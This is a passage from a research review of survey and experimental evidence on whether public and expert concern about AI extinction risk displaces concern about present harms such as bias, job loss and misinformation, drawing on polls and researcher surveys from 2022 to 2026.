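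The experiment could have produced the same pattern even if nobody worried about both bias and extinction. In a group of 100 people, 50 might worry only about bias and 50 only about extinction. If headlines about extinction made the second 50 more worried and didn't affect the first 50, average worry about extinction would rise and average worry about bias would stay the same, as in the experiment.

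The closest evidence about individuals is a factor analysis, in which ratings of existential and immediate risks loaded on different factors. If anything, this supports the weak version of the two-camp claim, that the concerns are separate, whereas Travis M. found a single dominant factor among sixteen worries. But two factors can correlate strongly, and Hoes and Gilardi don't report how strongly these two do. Anyone could calculate this from the public data, because participants in the third experiment rated every statement. The control group's answers would be best for this, because no headlines had shifted them.

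Mowshowitz overstates the results in a different direction. He takes them to show that information about existential risk "clearly" increases concern about immediate risks. After adjustment, only the first experiment supports this, and it used the capability question that Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust.

### How much five headlines can show

The headlines raised ratings of catastrophe, even though reading five of them in one sitting is a weak imitation of public debate. If people had a strictly fixed amount of concern, their other worries should have eased at the same time.

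A more serious problem is that the participants had already lived through a year of news about extinction when the experiments began. If that news had distracted people from bias, it would have distracted the control group too. The experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, so they would not detect an effect that builds up over months. Polls taken after the warnings of September 2026 cover people who have heard much more, but they have no control group.

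Extinction talk may also distract few people because few respond to it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that existential risk campaigns have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the team wants to find messages that mobilise people, so they have a practical interest in the answer. Their result fits the modest shifts that Hoes and Gilardi found.

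Another objection is that participants can rate every risk highly, whereas a voter choosing between candidates or an agency with a fixed budget has to give something up. Hoes and Gilardi did collect answers closer to real choices. They asked participants to rank risks and to say how important other social issues were. In the first two experiments they also let participants sign a petition for responsible AI, and in the second they asked about support for AI policies. The article reports results only for the three ratings. The petition results would be especially interesting because signing is an action, though a small one.

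Because the experiment sampled the public, it also provides little evidence about lawmakers, editors and foundations, who were the main worry of people like Calo. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee found fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, rightly treats the experiment as evidence against distraction within individuals and leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites the opposing argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

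The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about AI hype, once made the distraction argument but later said he had been wrong, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thought events had supported neither. He thought the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were unwilling to cooperate. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out, so the experiment wasn't the reason.

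A commenter under Mowshowitz's post pointed out that even if talk of extinction doesn't change concern about bias, talk of bias might still reduce concern about extinction. The experiments could test this because one group read only about present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi give regression results only for the catastrophe headlines.

### A limited stock of worry

The distraction claim resembles an idea that the psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s. She suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worry about one threat goes down as worry about another goes up. Most of the research has been on climate change, and some early studies supported the idea. For example, concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

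According to the affect-generalisation hypothesis, worry about one threat spreads to others. A rival prediction is that people may deliberately rank risks when several arrive at once, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls rational prioritisation. They can rank a problem lower without feeling any better about it.

The COVID-19 pandemic offered a good test because it gave almost everybody a large new worry at the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. Respondents' answers did not change detectably on three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But attention to climate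 change fell, with the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropping from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about it did not. They suggest that a finite pool of attention may exist, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

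Worry about one threat may even spread to others. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025, *Beyond the finite pool of worry*) asked 2,014 Ukrainians by telephone in autumn 2023 how much the war had changed their lives and how worried they were about extreme weather linked to climate change. Among those who said their lives had changed completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least. This is a correlation, and some of it may be due to response style, meaning how people tend to use answer scales whatever the question.

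Mentioning a second threat can reduce support for action on the first, even if it doesn't make people worry less about it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues with more than 21,000 participants in 17 European countries. Reminding people of the climate crisis raised support for fuel taxes by 12 percentage points, but the gain almost disappeared when the reminder also mentioned COVID-19 and Russian military aggression.

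The most relevant case for AI may be *Using the COVID-19 Economic Crisis to Frame Climate Change*, which tested the effect of telling people that climate change must take lower priority than the economic crisis. This reduced support for climate action in both experiments, and in the second it also reduced concern about climate change. Telling people that one problem should wait is different from telling them about another problem. The catastrophe headlines in the Zurich experiments stressed the danger from AI, and nothing in Hoes and Gilardi's description suggests that the headlines ranked that danger above bias. A speaker who said that bias can wait until extinction has been dealt with might do the damage that Calo feared. By the same logic, critics who call extinction talk a distraction may reduce concern about extinction, since they are also telling people what should wait.

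Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are evidence about worry and belief. Researchers studying climate change mostly find little displacement in these, so Hoes and Gilardi's result is roughly what one would expect. It is weaker evidence about attention and policy support, where displacement is easier to find.

### Media attention, funding and policy after 2023

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. It cites Grunewald (2023), who looked at what happened to attention and money in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023.

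Google searches for most of the ethics advocates and organisations he tracked held steady or increased. He also fitted a simple statistical model in which general interest in AI drives searches about both AI ethics and existential risk. Most of the effects of interest in existential risk on ethics searches were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright fell by the same amount, though copyright covers far more than AI.

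Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The UK's AI Safety Summit, held soon afterwards, is some evidence of crowding out, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness.

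This evidence covers what the experiments leave out, but it has no control group. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and interest in every aspect of AI was growing, so ethics organisations could have gained money and attention but still received less than they would have without the extinction warnings. Grants can also take months to approve, so some of those announced in 2023 may have been decided before the warnings. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, considers each piece of evidence weak and claims only that the data give some reason to doubt that the warnings took money and attention away from AI ethics.

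There is also evidence from LessWrong, an online forum where existential risk from AI is a founding concern. *From paperclips to bombs* traces how discussion there shifted towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and a little further after GPT-4. Most contributors wrote about the full range of risks, and the analysis found no sign of the forum splitting into ideological camps. Writing about a risk isn't the same as worrying about it, and forum members aren't typical of other people. But constant talk of extinction on the site did not stop people from turning to nearer dangers.

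## National polls that ask about several harms

The best national polls have larger and more representative samples than most of the studies so far. But pollsters seldom ask about both kinds of harm, and when they do, they usually publish only the overall results for each question.

### Pew's comparison of the public with AI experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed comparison of the two groups. Pew surveyed 5,410 U.S. adults in August 2024, from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, found among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Some of those conferences covered ethics, policy and social science, so the experts were not all engineers. The expert results describe only those who replied, because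 no reliable figures exist for weighting the answers to match the whole field.

The table gives the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned about a harm.

| Worry | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

The list also included impersonation, misuse of personal data, and people not understanding what AI can do. Nothing on the list is about catastrophe. Pew found that 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI affects their own lives, but that question was not about AI escaping human control.

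The survey therefore can't test the two-camp claim, but it complicates the idea that a person's general level of worry about AI determines how much they worry about each harm. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. Yet the experts were as worried as the public about bias and slightly more worried about misinformation. They were much less worried about jobs and human connection.

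Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, uses the same Pew survey to say that experts and the public disagree on "nearly everything about AI's future". That describes the table above poorly, but it is a fair summary of the answers to a separate question about whether AI will have a positive impact over the next twenty years. For example, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

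### Few international polls ask about catastrophe

The opinion chapter of the AI Index is a good guide to what large surveys ask. It includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025, and a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Ipsos asked whether AI products make people nervous, and 52% said yes. It also asked what AI will do to jobs, and 68% of respondents in Canada and 67% in the United States expected it to eliminate them. Other surveys in the chapter cover trust, regulation, AI companions and human abilities such as creativity.

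The chapter reports no question about extinction or loss of control. The closest is a forecast of whether AI will cause a transformative event by 2040, which need not be bad. An older Elon University survey, published by Imagining the Digital Future, asked Americans about fifteen areas of life and found the most pessimism about privacy (66%), followed by jobs (55%) and elections (51%). Anyone relying on these surveys would think the public's worries about AI are all ethics concerns, because pollsters asked only about those.

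The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Of these, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. When asked about AI development, 48% preferred to pause it and 31% to continue.

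The poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 respondents across the six countries. The fullest breakdown by country is in *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a report from the Russian news site 72news.ru that relays the state agency TASS. It lists the shares who see such risks as 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. But the American figure matches the 48% who wanted a pause, not the 63% who saw a risk, so the site has probably mixed up two questions. If so, support for a pause is much the same in Western Europe and North America. These results include no ethics question to compare with the one about the risk of destruction, so they can't show whether the two concerns overlap.

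### How much overlap the toplines allow

American polls have recently begun to ask the same people about both AI ethics and AI safety. The clearest example is an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers.

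If both shares are 80%, between 60% and 80% of Americans gave both answers. At most 20% could have rated human control highly but not workers, and at most 20% the reverse. So there can't be two large opposed camps on these questions. But the correlation between the two answers could be anything from −0.25 to 1, so we can't tell from the poll whether the two priorities are unrelated or always go together. Human control is also a fairly mild safety item, since a person can think it very important without expecting AI to escape.

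A YouGov survey is more informative because it names extinction, though it asked about technology in general rather than AI. In the survey, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, and 83% about its effect on personal privacy. Given these figures, the share concerned about both extinction and misinformation must lie between 25% and 41%, and the correlation between the two concerns must lie between −0.52 and 0.36.

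Here 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation and 41% said they were concerned about extinction, so at least 43% were concerned about misinformation without saying they were concerned about extinction. At most 16% could have been concerned about extinction but not misinformation. These figures leave room for a sizeable group worried about ethics but not safety, but not for a sizeable group worried about safety but not ethics. Häggström's remark about who complains about whom suggests a similar imbalance, but any common worry paired with a rarer one will produce this pattern. It doesn't show that the 43% reject or resent concern about extinction.

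### Which cross-tabulations exist

A cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each combination of answers, would show the overlap. Reports on these polls break the answers down by party, age or gender, but none gives the share of people who hold both an ethics concern and a safety concern.

Two national polls come close to testing whether these worries go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, while age and party made little difference. This is the best sign from a nationally representative sample that worry about jobs goes with other worries about AI, and it agrees with the positive correlations that Travis M. found among his 403 volunteers. But "other aspects" could mean anything from medical research to AI harming people on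 its own, so the poll is only weak evidence about worry over catastrophe.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) compares how likely voters think extinction from AI is with whether they treat AI as a priority. It describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 27% of 6%, or 1.6%, to do both. Allowing for rounding, voters who think extinction likely seem hardly more likely than others to put AI among their top issues.

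Each voter could name only two issues, so someone who worries a great deal about AI may still have named the cost of living and health care. "Don't care" is therefore too strong a description of this result. The 6% who named AI presumably include some who were worried about jobs rather than extinction.

Respondent-level data would show whether the same people worry about AI ethics and AI safety. The AP-NORC poll asked the same adults about human control and about workers, so anyone with the file could easily count how many worry about both. Pew usually releases such files, but its 2024 survey did not ask about catastrophe, so it can only show how ethics concerns relate to one another. The simplest improvement would be for Pew to add one question about catastrophe.

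### Did the warnings of September 2026 crowd out other worries?

In September 2026 warnings that AI could kill humanity filled the news. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. About half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings sincerely believe them. If the warnings distract people from present harms, polls should show that concern about those harms fell between the summer and the end of September.

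Few questions are suitable for this test. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare, and most existing series stopped too early. The best series is from Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, which regularly asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 44% said more harm in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026. After the warnings, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, put the figure at 53%.

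HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* puts the March sample at 1,397 adults, and *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, gives 1,202 for September. With samples of that size, chance alone can move the difference between the two polls by about four points either way, and somewhat more once the pollster weights the data. Worry about everyday harm therefore held roughly steady and did not drop back to its 2025 level. A supporter of the distraction claim could argue that this worry may have been rising fast and stopped rising when attention turned to extinction, but with only one poll since March, nobody can tell when the rise stopped.

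CBS News described concern about jobs in September as wide, continuing and long-standing. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, majorities of both younger and older Americans had also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Concern about jobs evidently persisted after the warnings, though "continuing" is consistent with a change of several points.

Other polls show that more people were already coming to expect job losses. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% of Americans in late June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about AI's effect on jobs in June and July, after a first round of polling in February and March. If Annenberg repeats the question this autumn, the result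 will be a better test than any available now.

Concern about environmental harm, which is also a present harm, went up. An Associated Press poll published in mid-September, described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, found about two-thirds of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals also became more concerned about extinction. In 2023 they were slightly less likely than conservatives to be concerned that AI would end humanity (42% against 45%). By September 2026 the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

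Liberals' worry about extinction rose by 19 points. If that worry displaced others, their concern about present harms should have fallen, but the nearest available measure, which covers Democrats, rose. Liberals and Democrats are not quite the same people, and the two comparisons start in different years. Politics could also have raised both figures, because President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and his opponents may have reacted against him. Even so, these trends are hard to reconcile with the idea that progressives worry about present harms but not extinction.

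None of these polls measured worry about misinformation or bias both before and after the warnings, so we can't tell whether those worries fell, held steady or rose. Bias is the worry that critics of extinction talk mention most.

In May 2023, days before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, Quinnipiac found that 24% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. The figure was 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race rose between March 2025 and later that year, and that slightly more people were very concerned about particular impacts of AI. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell. This is the only decline in these series that clearly accompanied a rise in extinction worry, and it reflects what people expect in their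 own industry, not how much they worry about job loss in general.

Even a perfect series of polls would have no control group. The Quinnipiac release refers to warnings about rogue AI agents, and news of actual incidents reached the same people as the executives' statements. Such incidents could plausibly make people more worried about both extinction and everyday harm, which would hide any distraction the statements caused.

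### Concern, likelihood and priority

The share of Americans who seem to fear an AI catastrophe ranges from 6% to about 80%, depending on the question.

| What the question asked about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | AP-NORC, in Fortune, October 2026 | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
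| Degree of risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| The voter's two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |

Some of the spread comes from dates and samples, since The Argument polled registered voters before the September warnings and the others polled all adults afterwards. Most of it probably comes from wording, because one person can give all of these answers without contradiction. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone could reasonably be very concerned, call the risk moderate and want the government to prevent it. She would also say that extinction is unlikely, and might vote on the cost of living. Quinnipiac's question was especially easy to agree with because it asked whether AI "could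 potentially" threaten survival. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect, and "realistic" could mean possible to one respondent and probable to another.

Polls get higher figures for job loss when they ask whether it is likely than when they ask about concern, but the reverse is true of extinction. In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 56% were highly concerned about it. On extinction, 27% told The Argument it was likely, while 38% told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, not counting people with milder concern. Ethics concerns will therefore lead by more in polls that ask what is likely than in polls that ask about concern. Hoes and Gilardi's participants likewise rated present harms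 as more likely than existential ones but about equal in impact.

Question wording also affects how much overlap can be inferred from the overall percentages. If a single poll found that 71% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected extinction, the two groups might not overlap at all, whereas the answers on government priorities imply an overlap of at least about 60%.

Making people choose between two worries makes the same public look divided. CBS News found in mid-September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Since both were majorities, some people must have held both worries. Later that month, Quinnipiac asked which of two similar dangers concerned people more. People using AI to harm humanity got 52% and autonomous AI agents got 33%. The correlation between the two answers is −0.73, but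 only because nobody could choose both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI, although the poll question didn't measure how much more.

A limit on the number of choices has a similar effect. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 American citizens on 14–16 August 2025, let respondents select up to three likely causes of human extinction. Of these respondents, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Respondents who chose those three could not also choose AI, even if they also thought it was a likely cause.

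## Scientists surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT

The two-camp claim was originally about researchers, but most of the evidence so far comes from the public. Two surveys from the spring of 2022 asked researchers who work on AI a wide range of questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT some months after they closed, the extinction statement followed in 2023, and AI systems have since become far more capable, so neither survey can show what researchers think today. They are useful as a baseline because the warnings of 2023 cannot have caused any pattern in them.

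### Ten effects of AI, none of them catastrophic

*Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, surveyed scientists at American institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. In March and April 2022 Bao emailed 29,655 of them, and 2,352 completed most of the questionnaire, a response rate of 8%. People who replied only after the last reminder, who may resemble those who never replied, did not differ from the earliest respondents in age, gender or job title, but more of them were engineers and fewer were social scientists. After removing people from the arts and humanities and people who said their work had nothing to do with AI, Bao analysed 2,199 responses.

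The scientists rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The five risks were that AI would worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties, displace workers, and change what it means to be human. The five benefits were a stronger US economy, greater national security, better health, less bias in human decisions, and help in fighting terrorism.

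None of the risks is catastrophic. Four are plainly ethics concerns, and changing what it means to be human is too vague to classify as an ethics or a safety concern. A scientist who thought AI might kill everyone had no way to say so in these ratings. Bao chose effects that the news media often mentioned, so extinction was apparently not yet covered often enough to be included. The ratings also measure likelihood, so a respondent who gave job displacement a 7 may not have minded it.

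*Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) reports the American public's answers to the same ten questions, from a nationally representative survey of 2,700 adults in February and March 2020. The average ratings of scientists and the public differ by no more than 0.3 points on each of the five risks. Scientists rated every benefit as more likely than the public did, by between 0.4 points (less bias) and 1.5 points (the economy). Small differences are hard to interpret because the surveys were two years apart, but the difference on benefits is too large for the timing to matter much.

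### Five types of scientist

Bao sorted the scientists using latent class analysis, which looks for hidden types behind people's answers. Bao dropped two of the ten effects, less bias and changing what it means to be human, because they were associated partly with the risks and partly with the benefits. For the other eight, Bao combined the seven possible answers into three: unlikely, somewhat likely, and likely or certain. A model with five types scored best on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra types.

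In 2025 Bao and two colleagues published a further analysis in the *Journal of Risk Research*, with new figures for scientists and the public side by side. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysis's results, and the table shows them next to the dissertation's.

| Type | Risks | Benefits | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article |
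|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | Low | High | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Between the two versions, the sceptical share of the scientists fell by half and the ambiguous share tripled, though both used the same survey. The public's figures also changed. The original analysis in *Whose AI?* found no positive type and put 33% of Americans in a negative one. In the dissertation, Bao compared separate analyses of the two samples and recommended combining them, which the article probably did. Either way, the boundaries between types depend on the method, and only the ambivalent share of the scientists looks reliable.

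The sceptical and ambivalent types both see high risks from AI, and together they make up 50.4% of scientists and 46.5% of the public. Scientists look much less worried in the article's figures because few are sceptical and many are positive, but the two groups differ mainly in how much good they expect from AI.

### Did any type worry about some risks and dismiss others?

Bao describes no type with the crossed profile that the two-camp claim predicts, such as worrying about inequality while dismissing the concentration of power, or the reverse. The ambivalent and sceptical types rated all four remaining risks as likely. The positive type thought AI unlikely to worsen inequality or threaten liberties, but gave middling ratings to job displacement and to some people gaining too much power. Scientists as a whole also rated those two risks highest, so the difference need not reflect selective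 worry. The indifferent type dismissed most of the risks but gave job displacement a middling rating.

The four risk ratings had a reliability of 0.77. By the formula used earlier for the AI Anxiety Scale, that implies an average correlation of 0.77 / (4 − 0.77 × 3) ≈ 0.46, almost the same as among the Americans whom Travis M. and Palm and colleagues surveyed. Worries about present harms therefore seem to be about as strongly correlated among AI scientists as among the public.

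Bao also asked about benefits, which helps show whether some respondents habitually ticked high boxes. As in the German survey, that habit would push up the correlation between risk and benefit ratings. But benefit ratings accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in risk ratings, which implies a correlation of about 0.09 in size, probably negative. So the habit is either weak or hidden by a real tendency for people who see more benefit to see less risk. The habit is most worrying for the largest type, the ambivalent, because anyone who ticked "likely" for every item would have been placed there.

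These types are not directly about catastrophe, but some of Bao's other questions are a little more relevant to it. The table gives each type's average agreement or concern on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type, dissertation | Concern that AI will worsen racial discrimination | AI will have unintended consequences | Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|
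| Sceptical | 3.89 | 4.58 | 1.83 |
| Ambivalent | 3.29 | 4.43 | 2.29 |
| Ambiguous | 2.97 | 4.13 | 2.35 |
| Positive | 2.37 | 3.89 | 2.70 |
| Indifferent | 2.35 | 3.88 | 2.38 |

The types most concerned about discrimination are also the most cautious about unknown risks, and the order is nearly the same in all three columns. If people concerned about present harms tended to be impatient with talk of unknown dangers, the order in the last column should be reversed. This is weak evidence because "unknown risks" could mean anything from a faulty medical device to human extinction, and five group averages can line up even when individuals within the groups vary a great deal.

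### Did it matter what they worked on?

Sixteen percent of the full sample, about 376 people, listed the ethics and societal impacts of AI among their research areas. That group is large enough to show whether ethics researchers see AI differently from their colleagues. But when Bao tested what predicts a scientist's type, the analysis compared four broad disciplines and did not include whether scientists studied AI ethics.

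Views differed little by discipline. The odds of being indifferent rather than ambivalent were 2.4 times as high for life scientists as for computer scientists, and life scientists rated both risks and benefits slightly lower. Social scientists, presumably the closest of the four disciplines to AI ethics, rated the risks 0.04 points higher than computer scientists on the seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Social scientists also seemed less likely to be positive, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

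These comparisons hold political views and news habits constant. If social scientists see more risk because they are more liberal or read more political news, the raw gap could be larger. More liberal scientists were more likely to be sceptical than ambivalent, and those who followed political news most closely saw the most risk. But all the factors together explained only about 10% of the variation in risk ratings.

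Bao also expected scientists who collaborate across disciplines to see more risk and more benefit, but they saw slightly less risk and no more benefit.

### What language researchers thought about ethics and catastrophe

The other survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), did include questions about catastrophe. It ran from May to June 2022 and covered people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling human language and that produced today's chatbots. The results include only the 327 people, of the 480 who completed it, who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They amount to about 5% of the researchers who met that requirement. Americans are over-represented and Asian researchers under-represented, and 37% had heard about the survey through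 Twitter.

Respondents could fully agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or fully disagree with each statement. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to take a side, and the percentages exclude those who did.

| Statement, shortened | Agree |
|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence over the field | 74% |
| The carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern | 60% |
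| Building and releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% |
| Labour automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
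| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but Michael and colleagues left the term undefined and told respondents to use whatever meaning they preferred. Among respondents, 48% thought it inherently unethical to build systems that predict traits such as emotion or sexual orientation, and 25% thought that better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems.

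These statements differ somewhat from the worries that other surveys list. None is about bias or misinformation, and the one on automation does not specify whether the change would be good or bad. The AGI statement covers benefits as well as risks, so an enthusiast could agree with it as readily as someone who feared disaster. Only the last statement is clearly a safety concern.

### Were the same researchers worried about both?

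The overall percentages for carbon and catastrophe are consistent with any correlation from −0.92 to 0.61. Michael and colleagues also publish the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the questionnaire, the weakest of which has a magnitude of 0.28. None of the 20 links any of the four statements on AGI and major risks to any of the eight in the ethics part, so all 32 of those correlations must lie between about −0.28 and 0.28. That rules out both two sharply opposed camps on these statements and a general tendency to worry about AI as strong as the one among Travis M.'s respondents.

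Some ethics concerns were correlated. Researchers who thought private firms had too much influence also tended to worry about carbon emissions (0.35), as did those who thought the field focused too much on ever larger models (0.38). The four statements on AGI and major risks all correlated positively with one another. Correlations were moderate within each group and weak between them, as predicted by the weak version of the two-camp claim, which holds that the concerns are separate. But the weak correlations may partly reflect the range of topics the statements cover, from research priorities to regulation. Two people who worry equally about misuse can disagree about whether releasing a system is unethical.

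Michael and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers on which respondents differ most. The strongest combination, which explained 11.7% of the variation, separates people who think language models understand language from people who think the field is too focused on scale. The second group also tends to be more concerned about carbon emissions. These groups are the closest thing to two camps in the data, and they disagree mainly about how good large models are and whether to keep building bigger ones.

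The next combination (5.5%), which Michael and colleagues label "Concern about Fast Progress", joins the beliefs that AGI is important and getting closer with two ethics concerns, that easily misused systems are unethical and that carbon is a major concern. A further combination (5.2%) links the plausibility of catastrophe with the views that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, that work on explaining models is on the wrong track, and that the field will not do good in future. In this sample, the belief that catastrophe is plausible fit more naturally with pessimism about the field, although critics sometimes describe talk of AI catastrophe as a form of advertising for the technology.

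These combinations are all weak. The first eight together explain 41% of the variation. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers' views are hard to reduce to a few opposing camps, though *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) later found distinct patterns of belief among AI safety researchers.

Of those who expected NLP to have a positive impact in future, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not. Given that 87% expected a positive impact, these figures imply a correlation of about −0.20 between the two yes-or-no answers. But because optimists were so numerous, most of the people who found a catastrophe plausible were optimists too. They resemble Bao's ambivalent scientists, who also expected both large benefits and large risks.

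### Who found a catastrophe plausible

In the NLP survey, 46% of women found an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents, which implies about 32% of men. Among people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in the field, the figure was 53%. These results seem to conflict with a common criticism, made in a June 2023 Nature editorial among other places, that extinction talk is the preoccupation of a privileged and uniform group.

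Each group had only about 80 to 85 people, so each group's percentage could be off by about 11 points. Michael and colleagues still found the differences statistically significant. Most of those who found a catastrophe plausible were men, because men made up 67% of the sample. By rough arithmetic, women were 25% of respondents and 32% of those who found a catastrophe plausible, while people from under-represented minorities were 26% of respondents and 38% of those who found it plausible.

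In this sample, the worry was more common among less privileged researchers, which contradicts the idea that it belongs mainly to privileged ones. This does not refute the Nature editorial, which was about whose voices dominate the public debate. The people who signed statements and gave interviews in 2023 could have been a homogeneous group even if the researchers who privately shared their worry were not.

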